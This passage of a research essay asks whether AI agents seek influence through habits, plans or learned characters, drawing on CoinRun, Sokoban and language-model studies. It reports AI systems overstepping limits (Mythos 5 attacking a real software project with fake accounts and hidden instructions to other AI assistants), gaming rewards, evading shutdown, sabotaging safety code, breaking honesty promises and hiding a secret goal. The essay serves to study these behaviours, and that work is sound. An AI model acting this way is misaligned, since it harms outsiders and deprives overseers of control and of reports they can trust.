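The model makes many simplifications (*Physics of RL* acknowledges most of them). It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, adds up transfer from different environments, and trains on all the environments at once. It assumes that the AI could eventually earn full reward with or without reward-seeking. It also assumes that local skills don't help a reward-seeker, which is unrealistic, because an agent that works out what the grader rewards still needs the skill to do it. Dropping that assumption would make training more likely to favour reward-seeking.

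One commenter wanted the model to include how much training each skill takes. If reward-seeking depends on local skills in every environment, improving those skills might be more effective than adding reasoning about reward. But one general skill could take much less training than a thousand local ones. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so a pattern can't be reward-seeking just because it is general.

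Another commenter argued that the model treats two distinctions as one. An AI can plan ahead without treating its reward as something it could change, and it can learn step by step to tamper with its reward without planning ahead. Another doubt was about how quickly reward-seeking skill would improve, because a drive specific to one context might make the best strategy in that context easier to notice.

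*Physics of RL* proposes a direct test. Researchers would fine-tune a language model to reason about reward some of the time, choose environments where this reasoning helps, and train copies of the model on different numbers of those environments. They could measure the skill gap and the transfer, and check whether copies trained on more environments became reward-seekers from a smaller prior.

Existing results don't settle when training favours a general aim over local habits. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) compares agents' success at the end of one set of tasks with their success at the start of another. As the first set becomes more varied, the difference shrinks towards zero. This is good evidence that variety broadens behaviour, but either broad habits or a general aim could explain the result. The agents with the most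 varied training also learned the least from a later sequence of tasks, whatever the size of their networks. If the same is true of larger systems, the habits or aims that such training produces may be hard to change afterwards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that reward-seeking tended to increase while OpenAI trained its o3 model. But the study compared earlier and later points in one training run and didn't vary the number of environments.

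A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, still lists what makes reward-seeking rise or fall as an open question. It suggests a cause other than variety, which is that training teaches an AI to put reward first whenever the AI notices that the rewarded behaviour differs from what its developers intended and does what earns the reward. A larger collection of environments may contain more of these conflicts, so a fair test of the diversity hypothesis would need to vary the number of environments while keeping the frequency of conflicts the same.

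### If variety does favour general patterns

If the toy model is roughly right, the training that makes habits broad enough to work in new situations may also replace them with a general aim. This would support the objector, because agents with narrow habits would miss most new opportunities for influence, and many of the agents that could use those opportunities would have a goal. For example, a reward-seeking server agent might accept the role of recovery contact because it expected a grader to approve, so it would be gaining influence as a means to reward.

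But the equations don't require the winning pattern to be an aim. *Physics of RL* notes that the same analysis applies to other patterns that help in enough training environments, and gives power-seeking as an example. A broad habit such as "accept whatever widens access" could also qualify, if wider access helped in most of the hundred permission systems and the agent recognised it in all of them. Such a habit would spread for the same reason as reward-seeking, but would not involve representing reward or influence. Because varied training favours patterns that transfer, it favours goals over habits only if goals transfer better.

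A developer who adds permission systems to make the server agent more reliable could end up with either kind of agent, and both might accept the role of recovery contact. A version of the devaluation test could tell them apart. If the agent came to believe that graders now penalised unnecessary access, only the reward-seeker would immediately stop asking for it.

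## Do game-playing networks pursue goals in levels unlike those they trained on?

Small networks that play video games can help researchers distinguish a general aim from a broad habit. Researchers choose every training level, so they can later change one feature and know that it is new to the network. They can also read and alter the network's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. Trained agents in the game CoinRun ran competently to the wrong place, while networks playing Sokoban learned to plan.

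### A coin in the wrong place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place they could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills outside the training distribution but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded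 for. The reward was correct, but in every training level an agent that reached the right-hand end also reached the coin, so the agents' behaviour in training was consistent with either aim.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that ignored the screen and chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the final wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The coin may still have had a slight effect on Langosco and colleagues' agents, which missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

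When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it, and more variation helped further. A second game, in which a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, needed more variation. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers varied the cheese's position across quite a large region around it. This may be because a mouse that heads for the corner usually finds cheese that is nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets nothing.

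The test levels contained familiar obstacles in new arrangements, and the agents handled those well. They failed when two cues that had gone together in training no longer did, much as the mayflies failed on asphalt roads. Armstrong and colleagues got an agent to collect the coin in 71.70% of levels, but only by showing it images from the new levels, having a person choose between two possible goals, and training it further on the chosen goal.

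### Why running to the wall fits both a goal and a habit

An agent that runs past the coin seems to have the wrong goal, but calling this "goal misgeneralization" doesn't establish what is inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues apply the term when a goal describes the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does, using the method from *Agents and Devices*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a broader definition that explicitly doesn't require the model to represent a goal.

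Two very different networks could behave this way. One might internally represent the right-hand end of the level and choose the jumps that it predicts will get it there. The other might have only reactions, such as running right, jumping at gaps and waiting for monsters to pass. These reactions are enough in training because every level runs from left to right, and they work just as well when the coin is somewhere else.

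Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the final wall. The critic, a part of the network used in training, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, where the coin had always been, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, although it would have stopped there if it had chosen its moves by the critic's estimates.

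So the network stored a value for one outcome while its policy did something else. The policy can't have been steering towards the wall, but "as far right as possible" could be either a goal or a habit of pressing right. A better test would be a level where the only way to the right starts with a long, visible detour to the left. An agent that planned a route to the right-hand end could take the detour, while one with only learned reactions would have no reason to go left. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization (learned internal search).

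### Collecting keys that open nothing

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to influence-seeking, because it involves a resource. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

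The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Its tendency to gather a useful resource therefore carried over to a situation where more of the resource was no use, and pictures of the resource also triggered it.

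Shah and colleagues found something similar with shields. Their agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and picking up a shield protected it from one collision. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, didn't have this problem.

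Both agents kept collecting a resource in new situations, though there was no evidence that they represented what it was for. But the keys and shields looked the same as in training, and the agents picked them up in the same way, so these were new instances of a familiar cue.

### Planning without a built-in world model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In a common version with four boxes, the player loses 0.1 points for each step, earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle, and gets no points for predicting or planning.

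In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a network that is very good at this game. It is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal memory from one step to the next, and this memory is a grid that matches the board. The best-known version runs through its three layers three times before each move. The network has no separate component for predicting what a move will do. It solved more puzzles when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which suggested that it was planning, though learned rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

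Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next be pushed off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square and had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

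When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they met. The network also dropped routes that would not work. In one puzzle, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box and its target, but it switched to a longer route after a few more rounds of computation.

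### Changing the plan

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory of squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the puzzle by the long route.

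| Layer altered | Player takes the long path | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The CoinRun experiments lack this kind of evidence. Changing the arrows changes what the network does many steps later, so the arrows are more than an observer's convenient description.

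Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network could pass up an early gain. In these puzzles, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the target permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the puzzles, the network needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps of standing still when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this if a route had to be built backwards from the far end before it could affect the first push.

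In a related set of 200 puzzles, the network solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it. Writing the missing part of the plan into its memory could have the same effect as the extra time. These puzzles resemble an opportunity that requires a loss before the gain, but they are an easier case because training included many puzzles in which a hasty push made the puzzle unsolvable, and so rewarded this kind of patience.

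### More boxes, moving walls and larger boards

The network trained only on puzzles with four boxes. Guez and colleagues had found that such networks could solve puzzles with more, and Bush and colleagues showed examples with five and six boxes in which the network formed routes for the additional ones. It even formed routes on boards without the player. With the extra boxes, planning carried over both to more instances of a familiar object and to new combinations of familiar pushes.

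Changing the walls in the middle of a puzzle was a harder test, because walls never moved in training. Bush and colleagues give five examples in which a new wall blocked the planned route, and the network found another way round in all of them. They give five more in which they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The network took the shorter route in three and kept to its old plan in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Ten chosen examples can't give a reliable success rate, but they show that a system with a plan and a suitable target can miss a new opening in full view.

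In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and used harder puzzles. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Interventions worked less often than on Bush and colleagues' purpose-built puzzles. On average, the network pushed the box in the direction the researchers had written into its memory 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they counted an intervention as successful if any alternative direction worked without obviously ruining the puzzle. The network seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box, and it usually returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped intervening.

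The original network can't play on larger boards because its final part, which turns the memory into a move, accepts only one grid size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with probes for the next move and combined their outputs across the board, without retraining the rest of the network. The modified network solved 221 of 486 puzzles no larger than those in training, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. The largest puzzle it solved had roughly three to four times the area of a training board.

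The success rate of 13% on the largest boards may be low partly because many of these puzzles came from collections that people find hard, and because the replacement part was less accurate than the original. A simpler test, in which the player only has to push boxes along a zigzag path, better separates the effect of size from that of difficulty. The network solved these boards at every size up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much thinking time it had. Its planning therefore works on boards well above the 10-by-10 size it trained on, but only up to a limit.

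### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, each storing one number per square. The researchers identified 59 that hold the plan. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

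The network builds a route in roughly four stages:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Small sets of weights copy each mark to the next square along, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

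The weights in the second stage encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a world model, although nobody trained the network to have one. The same weights apply to every square, which helps explain why the planning works on larger boards. The researchers got the network to solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board by multiplying these weights by 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues earlier reported, with low confidence, that the network did not compare competing plans. The competition between routes in the fourth stage looks like a simple form of comparison. In their 2025 paper, they conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose internal values differ from its reward. Training penalised every step, but the plan channels don't record route length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first, and the researchers used this to make it take the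 longer of two routes.

By the strict definition, this network comes close to having a goal-like representation of boxes on targets. The marks that spread from a target represent getting a box there and help determine which push the network makes. Yet each part of the mechanism is a local rule about neighbouring squares, no more sophisticated than a bacterium's rule for tumbling. So simple rules can together amount to planning if they act on predicted positions as well as the present one. This makes it harder to divide systems into planners and kludges, and weakens the inference that a system made of local rules can't work out a new route.

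### What stayed the same

The Sokoban experiments show that a network can learn to plan even when training rewards only what happens on the board, and that this planning can carry over to larger levels of the same game. They support the objector insofar as the network handled new layouts by using something like an internal goal. But the boxes, walls and targets looked and behaved as usual throughout, and the player always had the same four moves.

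These tests include nothing like an unfamiliar way to gain influence, such as the server agent's offer to become a recovery contact. The equivalent in Sokoban might be a new kind of tile that carries a box across the board. The network's weights encode only the effects of ordinary pushes, so it would have no way to predict what the tile does, however well it plans. Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from something that had always accompanied it, but the Sokoban researchers didn't do the same with the targets. A network trained only on puzzles with targets along the right-hand wall might learn to plan expert routes to the wall rather than to the targets.

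Time to think was the nearest thing to a resource that the Sokoban network gained for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often moved in a circle before touching any box, which lowered its score but gave it time to improve its plan. When they gave it six extra thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. A probe found little sign that the network represented whether it was circling, so circling may be a habit that gains a resource without any goal of gaining it. They then trained new versions that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty, the more standing still replaced circling. But these networks had trained with this option for hundreds of millions of steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would use a new source of thinking time the first time it appeared.

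## Do language-model agents seek influence in ways their training never rewarded?

The Sokoban network always had the same four moves, so it could never find a new way to gain anything. A language-model agent can write code, send messages and open accounts, and any of these might give it influence in a way its training never included. It is also trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone rewards it for acting. If such an agent seeks influence in a way that was never rewarded, the behaviour could have generalised from other rewarded tasks or come from the text.

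### How narrow training spreads

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some fine-tuned models said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. They call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for a computer security class, for example, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause the wider change.

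Later that year, Taylor and colleagues built School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of over a thousand short exchanges in which an assistant games a stated scoring method on a harmless task, such as writing a poem. Models fine-tuned on it also cheated on new, more realistic tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown, though some of the other models showed no such wider change. The training examples did not involve avoiding shutdown or choosing a weak grader, both of which help a system keep its influence.

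Both experiments trained models to imitate examples. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic used reward instead. They told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, through documents or prompts, and then trained it in environments from the company's production training. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of episodes, its scores began to rise on all six tests of misalignment, which included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12% of the time. Scores did not rise in a matched run in which the researchers penalised cheating.

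Permission made a large difference here too. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but was 75–90% less misaligned on the other tests. Ordinary safety training on conversations was less effective, leaving the model well behaved in conversation but still misaligned on some tasks that required it to act.

These results contradict the strong form of the coverage claim, because the training changed behaviour in situations very unlike the ones it covered. They are weaker evidence that models will exploit new opportunities. Most of the tests were questions or staged scenarios with a fairly obvious chance to misbehave, and a model can generate text about wanting to rule the world without being able to work out how.

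### When cheating stays narrow

Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to the wider change. In a study published in June 2026, researchers trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on varied coding environments where cheating was possible. They used reward alone and never told the models what the exploits were. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. But both scored about zero on the same six tests Anthropic had used.

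Both models developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on written examples, so they weren't immune to it. The researchers also tried telling the models during training that cheating was terrible and evil, instead of permitting it. The models learned to cheat anyway, and their behaviour on the other tests hardly changed. When another team repeated Anthropic's experiment with open-weight models, cheating appeared reliably but wider misalignment did not.

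The spread of the cheating itself is more relevant to opportunities never met in training. In one test that the researchers kept out of training, the model could speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than it was supposed to have. GPT-OSS cheated more on this test as its training went on, but mostly by doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the results, which the researchers hadn't expected. In a maze task, the models could have searched the computer for the file that calculated their reward. They rarely looked for it, but did well when they did. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped.

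The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild drive to use them, not a general drive for reward. This is roughly what the weaker coverage claim predicts. They also gave other possible reasons for the limited spread, including too little training and too few tasks outside software.

Training may also do more to change whether a model uses exploits than whether it can find them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuning on examples mainly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. So a model that has never used a certain kind of opportunity may already know how to, and a small change in its training could be enough to make it start.

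### An attack on a real software project

The clearest case outside a staged environment comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking.

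According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 went outside the simulated network and attacked a stranger's software project. It submitted a malicious change to the code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer did not accept the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

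Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also assessed other incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and identified two recurring problems. These were biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

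In its notes during the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, 25 times for each amount of added information.

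With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people.

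Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also argued, circularly, that the exercise must have a permitted way in and that this must be it, since the model had found no other. All of the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the task continue.

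They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
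| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever attempted the attack, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it didn't expect the attack to work. The two models might therefore behave differently if the attack were easier.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because those models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have been less careful in the test than it would be on the real internet, because it usually stated that its tools were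 returning invented results.

### Familiar steps in a new combination

Mythos 5's attack was probably not a new kind of attack. Programmers submit changes to strangers' projects every day, and using fake accounts to apply pressure is a standard trick. Anyone who has read about the famous XZ Utils case knows the outline of what Mythos 5 did. In 2024, an engineer discovered that someone had spent years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in order to plant a back door. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the maintainer to hand over more control.

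The attack therefore seems closer to a combination of familiar steps than to an unfamiliar way of gaining influence. Mythos 5 still had to choose a target, fit the steps to it and keep going when parts of the plan failed. A habit tied to a particular form or phrase couldn't produce this behavior. But Mythos 5 didn't have to work out that controlling a project's code gives control over whoever runs it, because that idea is common in security writing.

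It is also doubtful whether Mythos 5 wanted influence. It tried to take control of someone else's software, apparently to get the flag, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it was most likely trying to complete the task. If it planned the attack for that purpose, it sought influence as a means to a represented goal, so its influence-seeking was not goal-free.

But the replays don't fit that account very well. If the maintainer had no connection to the test, taking over the project was unlikely to lead to the flag. An agent that chose actions by their chances of reaching the flag should have lost interest as the evidence mounted, much as a rat stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike. Mythos 5 carried on, perhaps because it didn't believe the added facts or saw an unlikely route as better than none. However, it could state the relevant facts when asked and still not act on them,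 which looks more like continuing a course it had already begun than planning.

### Habit, character or plan

At least three things could lead a language model to seek influence where no reward taught it to. A trained habit might carry over from similar tasks. If reward favoured persistence in thousands of hacking exercises, the model may persist with whatever target it encounters. The model might also plan, predicting the result of each action and choosing the one that best serves some outcome it represents. Or it might be acting like a kind of character it learned about from text.

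*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the explanation based on character. To predict text well, a model has to predict what all sorts of people, fictional characters and AIs would say, so it learns to simulate them. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Training the model to give a certain reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably careless or malicious, so a model trained to do this becomes more like such a person in other ways too. If the customer asked for the flaws, writing them is just following instructions and doesn't suggest carelessness or malice.

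This would also explain side effects that no reward could have favoured. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. They also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, and it planned to keep this hidden. They find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude any reason to want paperclips, though misaligned AIs in stories and thought experiments often want them.

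The paperclip example is limited because its opening words already committed the model to having a secret goal. Still, it shows how influence-seeking could begin without selection by reward or a long-standing aim in the model. Text about AI often describes systems that hide their intentions, copy themselves and resist shutdown. A model that takes itself to be such an AI may act the same way in a situation unlike any training task. This explanation fits the experiments by Tice and colleagues, in which text about well-behaved AIs made models much less likely to choose power or survival in a questionnaire.

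Whether such influence-seeking is goal-free depends on how the model produces it. A model doesn't need control as a goal if it just continues with what an ambitious AI would typically do next, as the server agent does when it gives a typical administrator's reply. But to predict a clever character in an unfamiliar situation, the model may have to work out what would get the character what it wants. It would then be representing an outcome and choosing actions that lead to it, and for practical purposes the character's goal would be the system's goal.

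Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On one view, the underlying model has no aims of its own and only runs the Assistant character, as an operating system runs a program. On another, the model does have aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those aims.

The three explanations predict different responses to the same changes.

| What a tester changes | Trained habit | Character from text | Plan |
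|---|---|---|---|
| How much the situation resembles training tasks | Behaviour weakens as the resemblance fades | Little effect while the role is recognisable | Little effect if the model understands the situation |
| What the trained conduct implies about whoever does it | Little effect | Large effect on other behaviour too | Little effect |
| What an action will lead to, with similar wording | Little effect until retraining | An effect if such a character would notice and care | Immediate effect |

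Asking for insecure code changes what the code implies about its author, so the large effect of asking supports the explanation based on character. Habit could explain part of the effect, because a model might learn to misbehave only when the request gives permission, but that doesn't explain the 38 states. Habit is the better explanation for the two models that learned to cheat from reward alone, because they hardly changed in other ways when the researchers called cheating evil, and their cheating weakened on tasks unlike those in training.

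The evidence for Mythos 5 is mixed. Its attack rate didn't change with facts about the target, which suggests a habit or a character committed to winning, but it did change in response to a direct instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, as happened with the safety training in Anthropic's experiment. They couldn't test this because they didn't have detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

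### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues developed a test that changes what an action leads to without changing the task. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers one way of writing code and the model's users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code the way its documents say the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

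The researchers had tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, but the models generalised too freely. For example, they had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favoured a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. The researchers checked the method on three versions of the model, trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please.

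Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs in documents, not in the prompt, because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test. The documents also never describe an AI acting on the preference, so they gave the model no example to copy. This matters for the explanation based on character, because models can learn behavior from descriptions alone. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, a model read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, and it replied in German when told to be Pangolin.

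The most striking result comes from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training that aimed only at capability. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete a task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
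| Late | 87% | 9% |

For their coding tests, Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, so that a rate near 0 or 100% doesn't hide a large effect:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. By this measure, the gap between the columns grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late model had broken its promise about as often before it read anything as it did after reading that the grader rewards completing the task. Most of the change therefore came from the copy that read that the grader rewards honesty, and much of the late model's honesty seems to have depended on that belief.

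In a separate experiment, a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

A fixed habit can't easily explain these results, because the late o3 model learned a new fact away from the task and changed its behaviour without practice, as a goal-directed rat does after devaluation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A representation of the grader that affects what the model does is at least part of a goal-like representation.

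But the outcome here is approval, not influence, and o3 had the same two options whatever it had read. The test also doesn't establish why a model wants approval. It might value approval for its own sake, seek it to protect some other aim, or be playing the part of an AI that is anxious to please. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, because a model may attend to graders there and not in ordinary conversation.

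### Reading a language model's map

Plans are harder to find inside a language model than in the Sokoban network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes, 7 to 15 squares wide, towards a marked square. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. About 87% of its moves were optimal. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias towards particular directions.

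The researchers trained a small network to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time and found the goal in 83–99% of cases, though it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. A simpler, linear predictor was right only 39% of the time on mazes 11 squares wide. The model therefore seems to have had a rough map of the maze, imprecise about walls and the exact positions of important places.

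Arghal and colleagues asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on this map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one, so some failures may have come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. But in an open maze two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so some of these matches could be luck. The decoded map also predicted the moves slightly less well overall than the real maze did (82.5% against 87%), unless the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal.

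They could also partly decode the model's plans. They could predict its next move 41.5% of the time before it began to reason and 66.5% afterwards. Before it reasoned, they could predict its first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. This is far above chance but far below the Sokoban results, where a probe could predict most pushes 50 steps ahead. The causal evidence is also weaker. Altering one layer at the points where the researchers had read the map didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. So the model may compute the map but not use it in the form they found.

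In one test, the resource was a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key.

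Langosco and colleagues' maze agent also collected keys it couldn't use, but it had learned to value keys because it was rewarded for opening chests with them. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B went for a useless key because keys usually mean progress in the games people write about. If they are right, an association from text led the model to pursue a resource that its instructions gave it no reason to collect. In the same kind of maze, the model seems to plan when it fetches the key for a locked door and to follow a habit or script when it detours for a useless one.

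### Testing for influence itself

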